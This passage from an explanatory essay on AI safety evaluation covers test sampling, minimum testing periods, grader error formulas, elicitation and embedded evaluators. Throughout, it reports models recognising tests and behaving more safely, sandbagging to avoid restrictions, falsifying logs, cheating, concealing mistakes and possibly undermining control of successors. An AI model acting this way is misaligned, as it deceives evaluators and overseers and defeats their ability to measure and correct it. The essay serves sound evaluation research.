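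A required core would provide that safeguard. The developer and the auditor, or a regulator, would agree on a small random sample of cases for every serious hazard, to be run before anything else. With ten hazards and 100 cases each, the core takes 1,000 runs. If no failures occur on one hazard, the 95% upper limit for its failure rate is about 3%, which is a loose bound but far better than no result. The main risk is that developers will train their models to do well on the core, so the cases should be secret or newly drawn for each model.

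Finally, the report can list what happened to every planned test. The 100-task example needs one line, shown here with two other invented evaluations.

| Evaluation | Planned | Started | Finished | Failures | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting protected files | 100 | 100 | 70 | 6 | Deadline; 30 long runs cut off |
| Helping with cyberattacks | 400 | 250 | 250 | 4 | Deadline; no runs cut off |
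| Concealing mistakes | 200 | 40 | 40 | 9 | Dropped; grader judged unreliable |

A developer would be most inclined to omit the third line. Dropping the evaluation may have been justified, but nine failures in 40 runs are a good reason for someone else to check the grader.

### Minimum testing periods

Disclosure helps a reader judge a short test, but it doesn't give evaluators more time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI law, says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, says that tests of substantially new systems often need the same. miclchen quotes both documents.

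METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5, and AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended 20 business days. METR's full set of tasks takes one to two weeks to run, so METR could run it at least twice in 20 business days. A run as long as MirrorCode's 19 days would fit only if it started in the first week or so.

A minimum period before public release does not address risks that arise earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that someone could steal a model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue harmful goals inside the company before any release test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a case in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote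 new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed in November 2026 that a fixed wait should come before internal use. A developer would file a hash of the model's exact weights with an auditor. For a set number of days, it could then use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to appear. The developer could continue training in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

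Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related rule with a different purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, one of which is to limit the speed of AI self-improvement. It recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

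Nobody can shorten a fixed wait when early results look good, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid at the end if the cases were shuffled and every run finished. A developer could still extend testing after bad results, and would then need an interval that accounts for the extension.

One objection is that the wait may do little to slow AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies a published model of AI development to Amodei's proposal. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. This forecast comes from a single model of a very uncertain process. If it is roughly right, it weakens the case for waiting as a way to slow development, but it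 also suggests that two months of testing for each new AI model would be a fairly small burden on developers.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying public release unless development and internal use are delayed as well. If only the release is delayed, the developer can go on using a model that outsiders have had no chance to examine. If the wait also blocks further training, annawang expects that developers would submit fewer intermediate versions for testing, since each submission would hold up their work.

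If a fixed wait begins when a company declares its model finished, the company also has an incentive to declare this too early. Testing may then cover a different version from the one the company releases. Filing a hash of the exact weights makes such a substitution detectable, but someone still has to decide how large a change should restart the wait.

The most basic objection is that a fixed number of days doesn't guarantee any particular amount of testing. A developer could file its hash, run a few hundred quick cases and wait for the period to end. OpenAI's experience also suggests that some failures appear only in real use, so a longer wait with the same tests might not find them. annawang mentions an alternative in which the wait lasts until the developer meets some condition. If the condition is a good result, the developer can keep testing until it passes. If the wait instead lasts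 until every run in the required core has finished, whatever the outcome, a good early result can't end it and no long run is cut off. A minimum number of days could also apply, to give outside testers time to design their own experiments.

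## Errors that remain however testing stops

A valid interval accounts for random error but not for bias, which remains however many runs are made. A large enough sample is only one of Kaur's three conditions for a valid inference. The test inputs must also resemble real use, and a pass must reflect real safety rather than skill at passing tests. In practice, the grader may make mistakes, the test may not bring out everything the model can do, the model may recognise that it is being tested, or the developer may change the model afterwards.

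### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the coding agent deletes protected files in 0.5% of its runs. The grader misses 20% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe runs. In 10,000 runs, the agent fails 50 times. The grader catches 40 of those failures and also flags about 100 of the 9,950 safe runs. The team therefore reports about 140 failures, or 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. The 95% interval is roughly 1.2% to 1.6%, and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong figure.

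If s is the share of failures the grader catches and f is the share of safe runs it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = f + (s − f) × true rate

The same grader would report a true rate of 10% as 8.9%, because missed failures then outnumber false alarms. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 4.8%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the reported one. A 1% limit becomes 1.79% for this grader, so a reported rate of 1.4% is below the limit instead of above it. But the team has to estimate s and f by having people label some of the runs. The method therefore subtracts a margin from the converted limit L′:

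margin = 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀ )

Here L is the original limit, n is the number of runs the grader scored, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and safe runs that people labelled. The model passes only if its reported rate is below L′ minus the margin. With large samples, this keeps the chance of passing a model whose true rate is at or above L to about 5%.

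Grading more runs shrinks only the first term under the square root. Feng and colleagues' main example has a 25% limit, 10,000 graded runs and 100 human labels. If the grader caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of safe runs, about 98% of the variance would come from the human labels.

The correction requires many more human labels when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 100 human-labeled runs would include no failures 61% of the time, leaving no way to estimate s. With 10,000 graded runs and a 1% limit, the team in the example would need about 14,000 random human labels for an 80% chance of passing the agent. If the team used only human grading, about 2,000 labels would be enough. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when an automatic grader is worth using. For this agent and limit, a grader that caught 90% of failures would meet that condition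 only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.2% of safe runs. Feng and colleagues also warn that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures.

The team can use human labels more efficiently by checking all 140 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the others. The reviewers would confirm about 40 failures and should find about one that the grader missed, which would represent about ten missed failures among all the unflagged runs. That gives the correct estimate of 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.21 if they had labelled the same number of runs at random. This is inverse-probability weighting again, except that here a run's chance of being checked by a human depends on the grader's verdict.

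Human labels can be wrong too, and Feng and colleagues note that people often disagree about what counts as safe. A grader's error rates can also change with the model being tested. If the team measured those rates on an older agent that deleted files openly, the rates may be too low for a new agent that hides the deletion inside a long script.

### Too little effort to bring out an ability

Elicitation is what testers do to bring out a model's capabilities, such as giving it more attempts, a larger token budget or better tools. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model.

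Suppose a suite has 100 hacking tasks. The agent succeeds half the time on 20 of them, 5% of the time on another 40, and never on the rest. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per task | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 50 | 57% |

A team that ran 1,000 similar tasks once each would get a precise estimate of 12%. That figure is right for an attacker who gets one attempt, but far too low for one who can try 50 times and see which attempt worked.

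Token budgets have a similar effect, as AISI's cyber tests showed. A team short of time may be tempted to cut the budget per run to cover more tasks. This would narrow the interval around its score, but the score would be further below what the model can do.

A score can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. UK AISI describes evaluators retesting a model after its developer adds tools such as web search, or after outsiders find better ways to use it. A capability result should therefore state the attempts, tokens and tools used to produce it.

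Extra attempts may not help if the model is holding back. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that detects a test can mislead evaluators by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or by behaving more safely than it would in real use.

### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this evaluation awareness as a problem for the external validity of its static tests, meaning whether their results hold outside the test. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and runs adversarial audits.

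Suppose an agent deletes protected files 2% of the time when it takes the situation to be real, and 0.2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test runs, the measured rate will be about 0.56%. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval would be about 0.4% to 0.7%, well below the 2% rate in real use. More runs can't correct this error because they contain the same clues that the agent is being tested.

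Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps only partly. If its written reasoning mentioned the test in half of the runs where it recognised one, the remaining runs would still give a rate of only 0.8%.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during one stage of training for the o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment training. OpenAI also measured how often the model reasoned more broadly about how it might be graded or monitored. In one test, this reasoning fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by release, and bad behaviour fell too. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

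Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

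An experiment on Anthropic's models found a different pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. In this experiment, though, a correction measured on Fable 5.1 would have been wrong for Fable 5.2.

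A team can check whether a model's beliefs about a test affect its results by running the same cases with and without a line saying that it is being tested, and with different stated objectives. If the failure rate changes a lot, it depends on those beliefs. If the rate stays the same, the result is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test without being told. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Apollo Research saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

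### Results from an earlier version

Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and outside testers sometimes receive one before the final version exists. OpenAI's o3 study compared a checkpoint from before safety training with the released model, using some of the same tests:

| Test | Bad behaviour at the checkpoint | Bad behaviour at release |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 95.2% | 0.7% |
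| Deliberately scoring low to avoid restrictions | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The checkpoint's results would have made one behaviour look far worse than it was and the other look better, so no single correction would have worked for both. These changes are also much larger than the random error in a test of a few hundred runs.

This is a good argument for concentrating on the version the developer will release. The public will use that version, and testers with only a few days don't have time to test a model that is about to change.

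Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is not enough. Like METR, it points to risks from internal use before release, such as a misaligned model corrupting its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, so testing the model alone cannot assess them. The paper gives evaluation awareness as a third limit.

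Both arguments can be right because they concern different decisions. A claim about public use needs results from the released version, while a decision about internal use needs results from the version staff are about to use. If testing of the final version stops early, the team can treat the checkpoint's results as predictions and correct them with a random sample of new runs, as it would with results from older models, but it shouldn't pool the two sets of results.

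### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company during development, with the same access as employees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving evaluators employee-like access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

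Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of two pilots at OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine control over themselves or their successors. The team will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Its staff will be able to read models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier tests, which should help them find grading errors and signs that a model recognised a test. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions,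 and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results on internal-only models, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Even so, an evaluator with six weeks can check the tests themselves, which is hard in the few days outside testers often get.

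### Checking the test before adding cases

In the file-deletion example, the grader's errors add about 0.9 percentage points to the reported rate. The standard error falls below this after only about 170 runs, and from then on grading is a larger source of error than sample size.

Suppose the grader has flagged 28 of 2,000 runs as failures, a rate of 1.4%. Another 2,000 runs would narrow the 95% interval from about 0.5 percentage points either side of that estimate to about 0.4. If a person takes ten minutes to check each flagged run, all 28 take less than five hours. About eight will turn out to be real failures, which lowers the estimate to 0.4% before allowing for failures the grader missed. If the release limit is 1%, the check is much more useful than the extra runs because it could change the decision.

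A short check on elicitation can be just as useful. The team could take ten tasks that the agent failed and rerun them with five times the token budget, which would use up to as many tokens as 50 ordinary runs. If the agent now solves three, the team should raise the token budget for the whole evaluation or report the score as a lower bound. If it solves none, the larger budget could still let it solve up to about a quarter of such tasks (the 95% upper confidence limit).

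The checks on elicitation and test recognition should come before the main run, because a team that finds a problem later has to rerun the affected cases. Grading is easier to fix afterwards if the team has saved complete records, because it can regrade the old runs with a better grader. Feng and colleagues warn against using the same labels to choose a grader and to measure its errors, so the team needs some fresh labels to measure the final grader's errors. People can start labeling as soon as the first runs finish, while the agent works on the next ones.
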